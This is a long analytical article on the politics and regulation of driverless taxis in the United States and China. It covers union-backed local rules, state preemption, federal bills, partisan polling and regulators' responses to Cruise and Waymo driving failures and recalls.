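| New York State | The governor withdrew a plan for pilots in February 2026 | None | Driverless taxis remain illegal |
| Boston | Councilors proposed in July 2025 to require a human operator | Still a proposal that November | None as a proposal |
| San Diego | The council asked the state for local control on September 14, 2026 | Unanimous | None, since it was a request |
| Minneapolis | The council required safety monitors on October 1, 2026, and the mayor vetoed the rule | 7–5 to override on October 15, with nine votes needed | None |
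| Washington, DC | A committee rejected a bill to allow paid rides on November 12, 2026 | Tied | Paid driverless rides remain barred |

Opponents kept driverless cars out of New York and Washington, where companies needed a new law before they could start, so opponents only had to block one. In Minneapolis, where no law prevented Waymo from operating, opponents lost despite winning a majority of the council.

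New York law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in the state budget to legalize commercial driverless-car pilots everywhere except New York City, where the taxi industry is strongest. She withdrew the plan a month later, before the legislature voted. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, credits the defeat to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. Their objection evidently went beyond the city's own cabs, since Hochul had left the city out. Union leaders also spoke for truck drivers, and a pilot in Buffalo or Albany would have made it harder to refuse one in Manhattan later. No official safety finding contributed to the withdrawal.

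**Boston.** The day after the July hearing, Murphy and fellow councilor Henry Santana announced an ordinance. According to *Boston Taxi Drivers Union Wants a 'Human Safety Operator'* (2025), from PJ Media, a conservative outlet that opposes the ordinance, it would bar commercial self-driving cars until an advisory committee had studied their effects on traffic and employment and made a recommendation to the mayor. Even if the mayor then allowed the cars, each would need a human safety operator. That requirement makes the study look like a formality, since Waymo couldn't get approval to run cars without an operator whatever the committee found.

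Most of the stated reasons concerned work. Councilor Enrique Pepén called the loss of livelihoods his main concern. Tom Mari, president of Teamsters Local 25, accused Waymo of wanting to make "trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs," as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. The local also backs a state bill that would require a safety operator throughout Massachusetts. Its sponsor, State Senator Paul Feeney, wants rules that keep people "safe and employed." A rival bill would license robotaxis but require a person in vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Lee expected Boston's ordinance to pass. In November 2025 it was still a proposal, according to Axios' *Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (2025), and Waymo was calling it an effective ban.

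San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge California's leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, CPUC staff had approved Waymo's latest expansion despite protests from the city's transit agency and taxi committee. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, describes the vote in the context of reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The unanimity probably reflects the council's lack of power as well as its convictions, because members who would have hesitated to ban Waymo could safely vote to ask for a say.

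Waymo had been testing fewer than ten cars in the Minneapolis area since November 2025, all with people behind the wheel. Minnesota has no law on driverless cars. Legislators of both parties agreed in the spring that the state needed one, but failed to pass it because they disagreed about safety and the local economy. Four of the thirteen Minneapolis council members proposed an ordinance requiring every driverless ride-hailing car to carry a licensed safety monitor who could reach the steering, brakes and accelerator and was paid at least the minimum wage. It cleared a committee 7 to 4 and would have taken effect in October 2027. Supporters told MPR News that the delay would give the city time to study the cars (*Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Robin Wonsley, a leading sponsor, said automation had a record of displacing workers.

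Waymo called this a "de facto ban," and the costs are consistent with that description. At the city's minimum wage of roughly $16 an hour, a monitor for 12 hours a day would cost about $190. An average Waymo makes about 18 trips a day, so the monitor would cost more than $10 a trip, well over half of the median Uber or Lyft fare in San Francisco. A company could afford that during a launch but not permanently.

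Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance and explained his decision on local television the day after the vote (Longworth 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Before the vote, his spokesperson had called the measure a disguised ban that would tempt the state to overrule the city, MPR News reported. Frey wanted the state to write safety rules instead. The council's 7–5 vote fell short of overriding the veto, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. It is unclear whether the city had the legal power to pass the ordinance, so a successful override might have led straight to court.

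According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), Wonsley promised to try again. The same week, St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections. The St. Paul study may be more useful, since it leaves room for rules less strict than requiring a human in every car.

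Washington, D.C.'s bill was the only one of the five that included money to offset the harm to drivers. Charles Allen, chair of the council's transportation committee, introduced it in May 2026. It would have let the transportation department license paid driverless service for the first time. Companies would have had to serve every neighborhood equally, keep running through a power outage and tell emergency crews how to handle the cars. City agencies would have reported on lost jobs. LegiPlex's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) describes a tax of $0.15 on each mile a commercial robotaxi drives, to fund public transit and support affected taxi and ride-hailing workers.

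At the July 13 hearing, the companies objected to the mileage tax, a cap on fleet size and a temporary ban on charging for rides. Business and community groups wanted to drop the cap and the ban, and to replace the tax with a per-trip fee. The opposition came mainly from unions, drivers and some advocacy groups, who cited safety and the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

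The tax would have taken more from each ride than the fee Atlanta's drivers want. At about nine miles per Waymo trip, it would have come to about $1.35 if it covered empty miles too. Drivers would still have received little compensation. At Waymo's present pace of about 1,000 miles a week per car, the tax would raise $7,800 a year from each car, or $7.8 million from a fleet of 1,000. Even if drivers got all of it, each of the 35,000 gig workers would receive about $220. Money for retraining could go much further if the city gave it only to people who had lost their income, but it would not replace a second job. The unions had sound reasons to reject the offer, although the bill's defeat left drivers with no fund.

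The committee's vote in November ended in a tie, which killed the bill and stopped Waymo in Washington (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins 2026) describes activists and council members arguing over job losses and public safety. The council's two-year term ends in December, so a sponsor would have to introduce a new bill in 2027. In Minneapolis, a month before the Washington vote, a majority of seven to five had failed to stop Waymo.

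### Drivers in Wuhan

Taxi drivers in Wuhan had no independent council to appeal to when they protested in the summer of 2024. A local taxi company petitioned the city's transport officials to limit Baidu's much cheaper robotaxis. It complained that the cars were taking ordinary workers' livelihoods, and that four of its 159 taxis had stopped running since April because their drivers earned too little. The petition spread widely on Chinese social media and started a national debate about automation and work.

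The city kept the service, and Baidu went on adding cars. Local officials in China compete to attract advanced industries, and the drivers had no election, lawsuit or committee vote they could use to delay one. Their complaint was much like those in Boston and Minneapolis. The different result suggests that how strongly people feel about jobs matters less than whether they have a formal way to block the service.

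### States that took the power from cities

Several American states barred cities from regulating driverless cars before many were on the road. Texas did so in 2017, and companies could then operate there with very little permission from anyone. In 2025 the legislature required state authorization for commercial driverless service, but it returned no authority to cities. Austin can count its emergency calls about sleeping passengers and complain to Waymo about them, but it can't cap the fleet or require a monitor.

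Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in 2015, and the legislature wrote the policy into law in 2021. The state had already taken away its cities' power to regulate ride-hailing, so no city council in the Phoenix area got to vote on Waymo. Georgia and Florida have been similarly welcoming.

California reached the same result with stricter rules, which the unions have had to fight for in the state capitol. The legislature passed Teamster-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human driver in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed a similar bill. In Washington State, a 2025 bill to put a safety operator in every automated vehicle never left committee. Lee points out that Newsom and Polis were both nearing the end of their final terms and that their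 successors might listen more closely to the Teamsters. If they do, state control may no longer protect the companies.

Preemption doesn't remove the objections. Councils that can't vote on the cars vote on related matters instead, such as San Francisco's garage and San Diego's resolution, or send their agencies to protest at the CPUC. These methods slow a company down with little downside for the council, which has no reason to propose workable terms. A city with limited powers, such as control over curb space and charges on empty miles, would have to weigh its demands because it would have to deal with the results.

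### The federal bills

Congress could settle the matter nationally but has failed to do so several times. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. The bill would have barred states from setting their own design, construction and performance standards for self-driving cars, but left them in charge of licensing, insurance and traffic law. It would also have raised the number of vehicles a manufacturer could exempt from federal standards each year from 2,500 to as many as 100,000. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, that October.

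The Teamsters had already won their main demand, because both bills left out heavy trucks. The Senate bill stalled anyway. A group of Democratic senators thought it was too weak on safety and objected that companies could force injured people into private arbitration instead of court. Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018 strengthened their case. The sponsors tried and failed to attach the bill to other legislation at the end of that year. In this case, concerns about crashes and liability did more to stop the legislation than concerns about jobs.

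Labor played a larger part in what followed. A 2021 bill from Senator John Thune to loosen federal rules died in committee after fierce union opposition, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that sees the unions' safety arguments as cover for resisting competition. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Transport Workers Union (TWU) and other unions wrote to both houses to oppose it, warning that it would end state attempts to keep driverless vehicles off the road. The Senate struck the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July. Many other groups opposed it for their own reasons, so the unions can claim only part of the credit.

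A new SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in 2026, would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year, require companies to document why their systems are safe, and again restrict states' power to regulate how those systems perform. Its effect on rules like the one in Minneapolis would depend on how courts read it. A city could argue that requiring a monitor is a condition of running a taxi business, which states and cities have always regulated, while Waymo could argue that the requirement is really a performance standard. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, by contrast, pledged in September 2025 to introduce legislation to ban the cars outright. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

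## Party politics and the culture war

Hawley is a Republican, while most of the council members who tried to restrict robotaxis in Boston and Minneapolis are Democrats or further left. Many commentators nonetheless think the cars have become a matter of political identity. On this view, people adopt their own side's opinion of Waymo, so another report on crash rates will persuade few of them.

In culture-war framing, a person's position on an issue signals which side they are on. People repeat a claim about driverless cars mainly because it suits their side, and would drop it if the other side took it up. Having political reasons for a view is different. A driver who opposes robotaxis because they threaten her income has an ordinary interest at stake, even if everyone she knows votes the same way.

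The idea draws on the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. They argued that people judge dangers through a settled worldview, so someone who fears one technology tends to fear others. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, tested this on a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans, sorting people into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious it considered local road problems such as speeding and drunk driving. That fits the theory, but it would also fit if some people worry about most things. People's answers on whether AI or humans drive better depended on how far they trusted AI, not on how worried they were.

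### When conservatives were the doubters

In a telephone survey in the fall of 2017, Michigan State University asked adults across the state whether they would ride in a completely self-driving vehicle, described as one that needs no human driver, and how interested they would be in owning or leasing one. *The politics of new driving technologies* (Mack, Miller and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 776 of the replies. Liberals and moderates were more willing than conservatives to ride in the cars and to own them. Both groups also saw more benefits in the cars than conservatives did, and liberals saw fewer dangers.

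*The Ideological Divide in Public Perceptions of Self-driving Cars* (Peng, 2020) found the same divide in a nationally representative panel. Conservatives and Republicans were more worried about the cars and more supportive of restricting them, although Republicans are usually more wary of regulation. Social conservatism accounted for most of the gap. When Pew asked about regulating AI in 2021, 61% of Republicans feared the government would go too far, while 64% of Democrats feared it would not go far enough (NHPR, *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars*, 2022).

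Peng also provides the best evidence that facts persuade some people less than others. People who knew more about the cars, or more about science, were less worried, but the difference was smaller among social conservatives. Peng suggests that people interpret new information to suit their worldview. Still, social conservatives who knew more were less worried, so the evidence is far from showing that facts don't matter.

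Conservative commentators objected to losing control of their own cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Confront a Political Viability Crisis*, a 2018 review of about 225 publications and organizations by the consultancy Baron, quotes the columnist Michael Walsh, who called the cars "emasculating, imprisoning, anti-American, and inhuman." A writer in American Thinker feared that the state would ration fuel and limit how many cars could enter a city each day. Writers on the left distrusted the companies, and environmentalists wanted money and attention to go to bicycles and transit. Baron concluded that opposition crossed party lines. The firm advises businesses on politics, so it has some interest in finding political danger, but the quotations do come from both sides.

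*Adopting AI* (2023) found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to support autonomous vehicles, other things being equal, but more likely to support autonomous weapons. Party made no significant difference to support for autonomous surgery. Support for autonomous vehicles was about 20% lower in the ten biggest car-making states, although that estimate is imprecise. Republicans evidently weren't reacting to AI as such, and people in places like Michigan may have been thinking about their jobs.

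### San Francisco and the rest of the country

By 2026 the loudest objections came from the left, and the best evidence of the shift is from San Francisco. *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports polling by GrowSF, a local advocacy group that favors the cars. Support in the city rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Supporters' most common reason was that the cars drive safely.

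The San Francisco Chronicle then polled 1,077 registered voters in 2026. According to Mass Transit, which reprinted the story, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively, 39% had mixed feelings and 2% weren't sure. The 42% isn't directly comparable with GrowSF's 67%, because the Chronicle offered a middle answer, which draws people from both sides. Among those who took a side, 70% were favorable in each poll.

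The Chronicle's respondents divided by ideology. Among progressives, 25% were favorable, 30% unfavorable and 43% mixed. Among moderates, 54% were favorable, 10% unfavorable and 35% mixed. Liberals and conservatives also leaned in favor, so progressives were the only group that did not. The 29-point gap in approval between moderates and progressives is large, but if opposing Waymo were part of progressive identity, fewer progressives would probably have mixed views. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run the city's transport agency, also has mixed feelings. He credits the cars with obeying the speed limit but faults them for adding to traffic and tending to park in bike lanes.

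The surveys differ too much to show that left and right have swapped places since 2017. Mack and colleagues asked people across Michigan about a car that hardly any of them had seen and that they might one day own, while the Chronicle asked voters in a heavily Democratic city about taxis that drive their streets every day. The earlier studies also grouped everyone on the left together, whereas the Chronicle separated progressives from liberals. Liberals could have been keener than conservatives across the country while progressives were the most doubtful group in San Francisco.

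National polls are a better test. In September 2025 The Argument asked whether people's own city or town should allow self-driving cars or ban them, and 28% said allow and 41% said ban. Liberals were a little more favorable than others, but no group had a majority for allowing the cars. In May 2026 YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens whether they would support driverless taxis where they lived:

| Group | Support | Oppose |
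|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 52% |
| Republicans | 37% | 47% |
| Independents | 24% | 54% |
| Men | 38% | 43% |
| Women | 25% | 59% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 39% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18% | 65% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 27% | 52% |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 44% | 43% |
| Northeast | 24% | 61% |
| West | 38% | 42% |

With about 400 Democrats and 320 Republicans in the sample, chance could produce a gap of eight or nine points between the parties, so a three-point gap means very little. Age, income, sex and region all divided people more. Other pollsters also emphasize these differences. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that 58% of men and 31% of women interviewed in July 2025 said they would probably try a self-driving taxi. It also describes differences by age and place of residence, but not by party. Gallup's April 2026 list of the groups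 readiest to own a driverless car included men, college graduates and people with higher incomes, but no party. Pollsters don't publish every breakdown, so these omissions are only weak evidence that party matters little.

Democrats and Republicans hold similar beliefs about the safety of driverless cars. YouGov found that 66% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought a car with an average human driver was currently safer to ride in than a driverless one, while 9% and 8% thought the opposite. Going by Waymo's crash record, most people in both parties are mistaken. Their similar answers suggest unfamiliarity with the record more than partisanship. The parties did differ on regulation, with 56% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanting much more of it, but they differ in that way about most industries.

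Conservative reluctance seems to have faded nationally without turning into enthusiasm. The main reason may be the change from private cars to taxis. Conservatives who love driving lose nothing when a taxi has no driver, while progressives who worry about workers and large companies have a new reason to object. The parties' views of the industry have also shifted, and Axios (2026) reports that Republicans now trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. Experience with driverless cars may also have helped. In a 2026 survey of 8,567 Americans, the TBD National Center, a transport research center at the University of Texas, found that people who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one. However, people who already liked the idea were also more likely to have taken a ride.

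### What each side's writers make of the cars

Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, told the Chronicle that progressive opposition may come from a general mistrust of corporations or a distaste for AI. Kelsey Piper described the same distaste in The Argument, writing that some San Franciscans who hate Waymos are angry about AI-generated text and images, and that the cars are the only AI they can physically reach, since "you can't vandalize ChatGPT." If that is right, people could blame Waymo for other companies' products even if its cars drove perfectly, which would explain some of the attacks on parked cars.

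Critics of the left have presented its opposition to driverless cars as characteristic of Democrats. In *The war on Waymo*, the journalist Marc Gunther contrasts Florida, Tennessee and Texas, where Waymo has recently opened, with New York, Boston, Minneapolis and Seattle, where it has met resistance. He says California is the only liberal state friendly to Waymo, and only because Governor Newsom overcame local officials. He attributes the resistance to a mindset that also led liberals to oppose nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and e-cigarettes.

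Gunther raises a good puzzle for anyone who thinks the dispute is only about jobs. Mayor Mamdani of New York wants free and fast buses, and progressives like them even though they would also take fares from taxi drivers. Gunther answers that buses are not intended to kill jobs, while driverless cars are designed to replace drivers. Another, more practical answer is that buses employ drivers, many of them in unions.

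Support for Waymo also doesn't have a settled partisan meaning. New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called himself a "Waymo Democrat" and proposed a party that would put the cars in every city. In *From Atari to Waymo*, the conservative writer Steve Hayward mocked this as a repeat of the "Atari Democrats" of the 1980s, who tied their image to a video-game company that soon collapsed. Gunther, by contrast, criticizes Democrats for disliking Waymo. Commentators like Gunther and Hayward already had a quarrel with Democrats and used the car to illustrate it.

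### The claim that the cars see dark skin less well

In spring 2026, an essay by Xochitl Gonzalez in The Atlantic repeated a claim that driverless cars are "less able to detect people of color." The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traced the claim to its origin. Gonzalez had cited the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which wrote that studies had shown this but did not link to any.

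The most likely source was a study that King's College London publicized in 2023. Researchers ran pedestrian-detection software on images and counted how many people it missed. In the first version of their paper, the software missed 31.05% of light-skinned pedestrians and 38.58% of dark-skinned ones, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. In the version that a computing journal later published, it missed 30.15% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of dark-skinned ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. In The Argument's view, the gap went away because the researchers had switched to a better image setup.

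The published paper still reported that the software missed more children than adults, and more women than men at night. The gap for children makes sense because they are smaller. The Argument suspects that the result for women is a fluke, since the paper reports many tests without correcting for their number. The Argument found only one other study with a racial gap, from 2019, when the software was much weaker.

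Neither study tested a Waymo. Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar, which don't depend on skin color. Missing three in ten pedestrians in a set of images also doesn't mean a car would miss that many on the road, because it sees each person repeatedly as it approaches. The worry would apply more directly to Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, though The Argument doubts that modern software has the problem. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have. That figure isn't broken down by race, so it can't rule out a gap, but it makes it unlikely that the cars are more dangerous to dark-skinned pedestrians than human drivers are.

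The claim was worth taking seriously in 2023, but by 2026 the evidence no longer supported it. It probably persisted because it fit what many progressives already believed about technology companies. Carelessness could also explain it, since writers who trust an organization of scientists don't usually check whether it cites any sources.

The Argument asks opponents of driverless cars to say openly that they dislike them. Its writer respects and partly shares that preference, fearing that nothing as good will replace gig work, but thinks that anyone who wants a ban should accept that it would mean more road deaths, and that calling the cars racist is a way to avoid saying so.

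### A human driver, foreign staff and Chinese cars

Hawley argues from the right that driving should stay a human job, and he has also worked with the Teamsters on labor bills. His position has a history in his party. Baron recorded that Elaine Chao, President Trump's first transportation secretary, was "very concerned" about what driverless cars would do to jobs, and that important states in Trump's 2016 victory had an unusually high share of people who drive for a living. On this issue, a Republican who wants working-class votes wants nearly the same law as a Teamsters official in Boston.

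Other objections appeal to national security. Under questioning from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, a Waymo executive told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the company's remote assistance staff work in the Philippines. Critics asked whether people abroad should have any influence over cars on American streets. Waymo says these workers advise the cars but don't steer them. Waymo's new vehicle, the Ojai, raises a similar worry because Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese company Geely, builds it. Waymo replies that it installs its own computers and sensors in Arizona. Federal rules already restrict Chinese software in connected cars, starting with 2027 models.

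Crilly (2026) extended the argument to the capital in *When Waymo meets motorcades*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner. Crilly warned of enormous traffic jams if robotaxis met official motorcades, and asked how lawmakers would view this as a matter of national security.

These objections contain claims that people can check, even though they sound partisan. Waymo could answer most of them by hiring its remote staff in the United States and buying cars from a different manufacturer, though both changes would cost money. A senator who then promptly found a new reason to oppose the cars would look more like a culture warrior than someone with a security concern.

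### Unions and state law as the better explanation

A competing explanation is that opposition depends on the strength of unions and the wording of local law, and that commentators attach party labels afterward. The order of events supports this, since Arizona and Texas had opened their roads to driverless cars by 2017, when conservatives were still the more reluctant side. If voters' feelings had determined the law, Republican states should have been slow to allow the cars. Their legislatures were probably following a general preference for light regulation.

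The contrast between red and blue places is also partly a result of state preemption. Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta all have Democratic mayors, and nobody knows whether their councils would have refused the cars if they'd had a vote. Union strength differs too. In 2024, about a fifth of New York's workers belonged to a union, against roughly one in twenty in Florida and fewer in Texas, Georgia and Arizona, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Union strength and party go together so closely across the states that comparing states can't separate their effects.

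California has strong unions and a Democratic government, yet most of Waymo's trips take place there, because the state rather than its cities decides whether to allow them. Governor Newsom in California, Governor Polis in Colorado and Mayor Frey in Minneapolis, all Democrats, blocked the rules that unions preferred. Governor Hochul, who proposed New York's pilots, is also a Democrat. Most of the serious fights over robotaxis have taken place inside the Democratic Party, where a union's endorsement can decide a primary.

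Unions and state law can't explain why San Francisco's progressives and moderates disagree so much, since both groups live under the same rules and see the same cars. Political identity may explain some of the gap. But progressives also tend to care more about drivers' incomes and Alphabet's power, and a good crash rate doesn't address either concern. Opinion in the city as a whole shifted 23 points in favor of the cars in two years, which would be hard to explain if most people's views of them were mainly expressions of political identity.

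## Driving errors that cause no crash

California law protected Waymo from hostile city councils for years. But in November 2026 the state's DMV took the company's cars off the freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones and the DMV thought they would do it again. These errors had hurt nobody, and the agency did not cite jobs, privacy or politics.

Decisions like this support another view, that regulators act mainly on how the cars behave in traffic and whether the company tells them the truth. A car can block a fire engine, pass a stopped school bus or drive between the cones of a work zone without adding to its crash count, and the count is unreliable if the company hides things. If this view is right, concerns about jobs or surveillance will not decide what regulators do, and a low crash rate will not be enough to satisfy them.

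### Fire engines in San Francisco

By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 cases of robotaxis getting in its way that year. In January a Cruise car rolled toward the hoses at a fire and stopped only after firefighters broke its front window. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said the cars were "not ready for prime time." Her crews had to leave a fire to deal with an empty car that nobody could tell to move.

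The CPUC approved paid service on August 10 anyway, by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds accepted that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed the cars could make the roads safer. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* requires a company to already hold a DMV permit, so the commission could leave the DMV to judge much of how the cars drive.

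A week later, on August 17, a Cruise car and a fire truck on an emergency call collided at an intersection, and the car's passenger went to the hospital. The next day the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night. This is some evidence against the view that conduct matters more than crashes, since the DMV restricted Cruise within a day of one crash, while 55 earlier complaints had not led to a change in any permit.

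The complaints did eventually change the rules. Under regulations California issued in April 2026, a company's cars must leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an electronic request from emergency officials, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If cars enter anyway, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The regulations also set standards for remote staff and require more data from the companies, Sierra Daily News reports. The CPUC sets no comparable time limit for answering a frightened passenger's call.

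### What Cruise left out

In September 2023, Cruise published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers. A week later, on the night of October 2, one of Cruise's cars ran over a pedestrian whom a hit-and-run driver had thrown into its path. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash to avoid blocking the road, and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

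Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and the agency learned about the dragging from another part of government. Cruise replied that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it all over a poor internet connection and had relied on it to show the dragging instead of mentioning it. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators, but it blamed an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

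On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, though not its permit to test with a safety driver. The agency said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Neither ground refers to a crash rate, and the 65% figure did not prevent the suspension.

Other authorities punished Cruise only for its reporting. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The CPUC's penalty was $112,500. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines mattered far less than the permits.

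In January 2026 a Waymo car also hit a pedestrian, a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026), but Waymo kept its permits. The pedestrian Cruise hit was injured much more badly, so comparing the two cases can't show how much a company's honesty affects whether it keeps its permits. But hitting a pedestrian is evidently not enough by itself to make a company lose them.

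### Cars that all stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymos stopped at intersections and stayed there as traffic built up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they see. So many requests came in at once that they backed up, and each car waited in the road for its answer. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without trouble, and promised to give the cars information about outages so that they would hesitate less. Two California agencies looked into it, but neither took away a permit. The Washington, DC, bill of May 2026 was evidently written with such an event in mind,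 since it would have required companies to keep running through a power outage.

Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan in April 2026 was more dangerous, because some of the cars stopped on freeways. A crash rate would record the collisions that followed, but not the blocked lanes. It also wouldn't show that the cars stopped together, which is why this kind of failure alarms a city. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls on one day in 1,000. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls on a typical day, and a tow truck deals with it. If a shared fault stalls all the cars together, the average is the same, but the city has 999 days without a stall and then 1,000 stalled cars in one evening.

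### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 a news report showed a Waymo passing one in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Because Waymo's fleet drives so many miles, NHTSA thought there had probably been similar cases before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed to recall 3,067 vehicles that December, gives the company's account of the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, a software release for most of the fleet changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing. Cruise's car had dragged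 a woman while trying to get out of the way of traffic. In both cases, a feature meant to stop robotaxis from obstructing others made a car move when it should have stayed still.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. By then police or schools had issued 12 citations for it, but no car had hit anyone. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

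Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and asked the company to stop running its cars while children were traveling to and from school. An NHTSA official asked Waymo in an email of November 24 whether it would do so (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. By January the district had counted about two dozen cases.

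The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents, reconstructs the best-documented case from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car.

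Of the six vehicles that illegally passed the stopped school bus, the Waymo had hesitated longest, and it went forward because of a person's mistake. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)), and the other five cars make that easier to believe. Settling the question would require the number of illegal passes per stopped bus for each kind of driver, which neither Waymo nor the investigators have published. Whatever the rates, the law requires every driver to stop every time, so a robotaxi that passes a bus has broken it however many people did the same that morning.

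Federal scrutiny grew as the violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a case from March 25 to its investigation. The NTSB can't order a company to do anything, but its findings carry weight. Philip Koopman, the engineering professor who doubts the death statistics, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. The wrong answer from Michigan also drew attention to the remote staff, who were already part of a Senate investigation, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet.

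On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished fixing every car. Waymo may simply have misjudged its fix, but NHTSA relies on manufacturers to say when a defect is gone, and it now has less reason to accept Waymo's word.

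### Construction zones and the freeway restriction

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past the signs for a closed ramp in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. The company stopped freeway driving again the next day.

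These 13 cases appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo attributed the fault to software that failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The fix made the cars better at recognizing work zones, slowed them when they might be in one, and made it easier for remote staff to help. It was Waymo's second recall in just over a month. The first was for cars that could drive into flooded roads, as an empty one had done in San Antonio in April.

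Waymo started returning to freeways on June 25, though *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as gradual in late July. The recall did not stop the company from growing. In August, the CPUC let it expand its areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles and start service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

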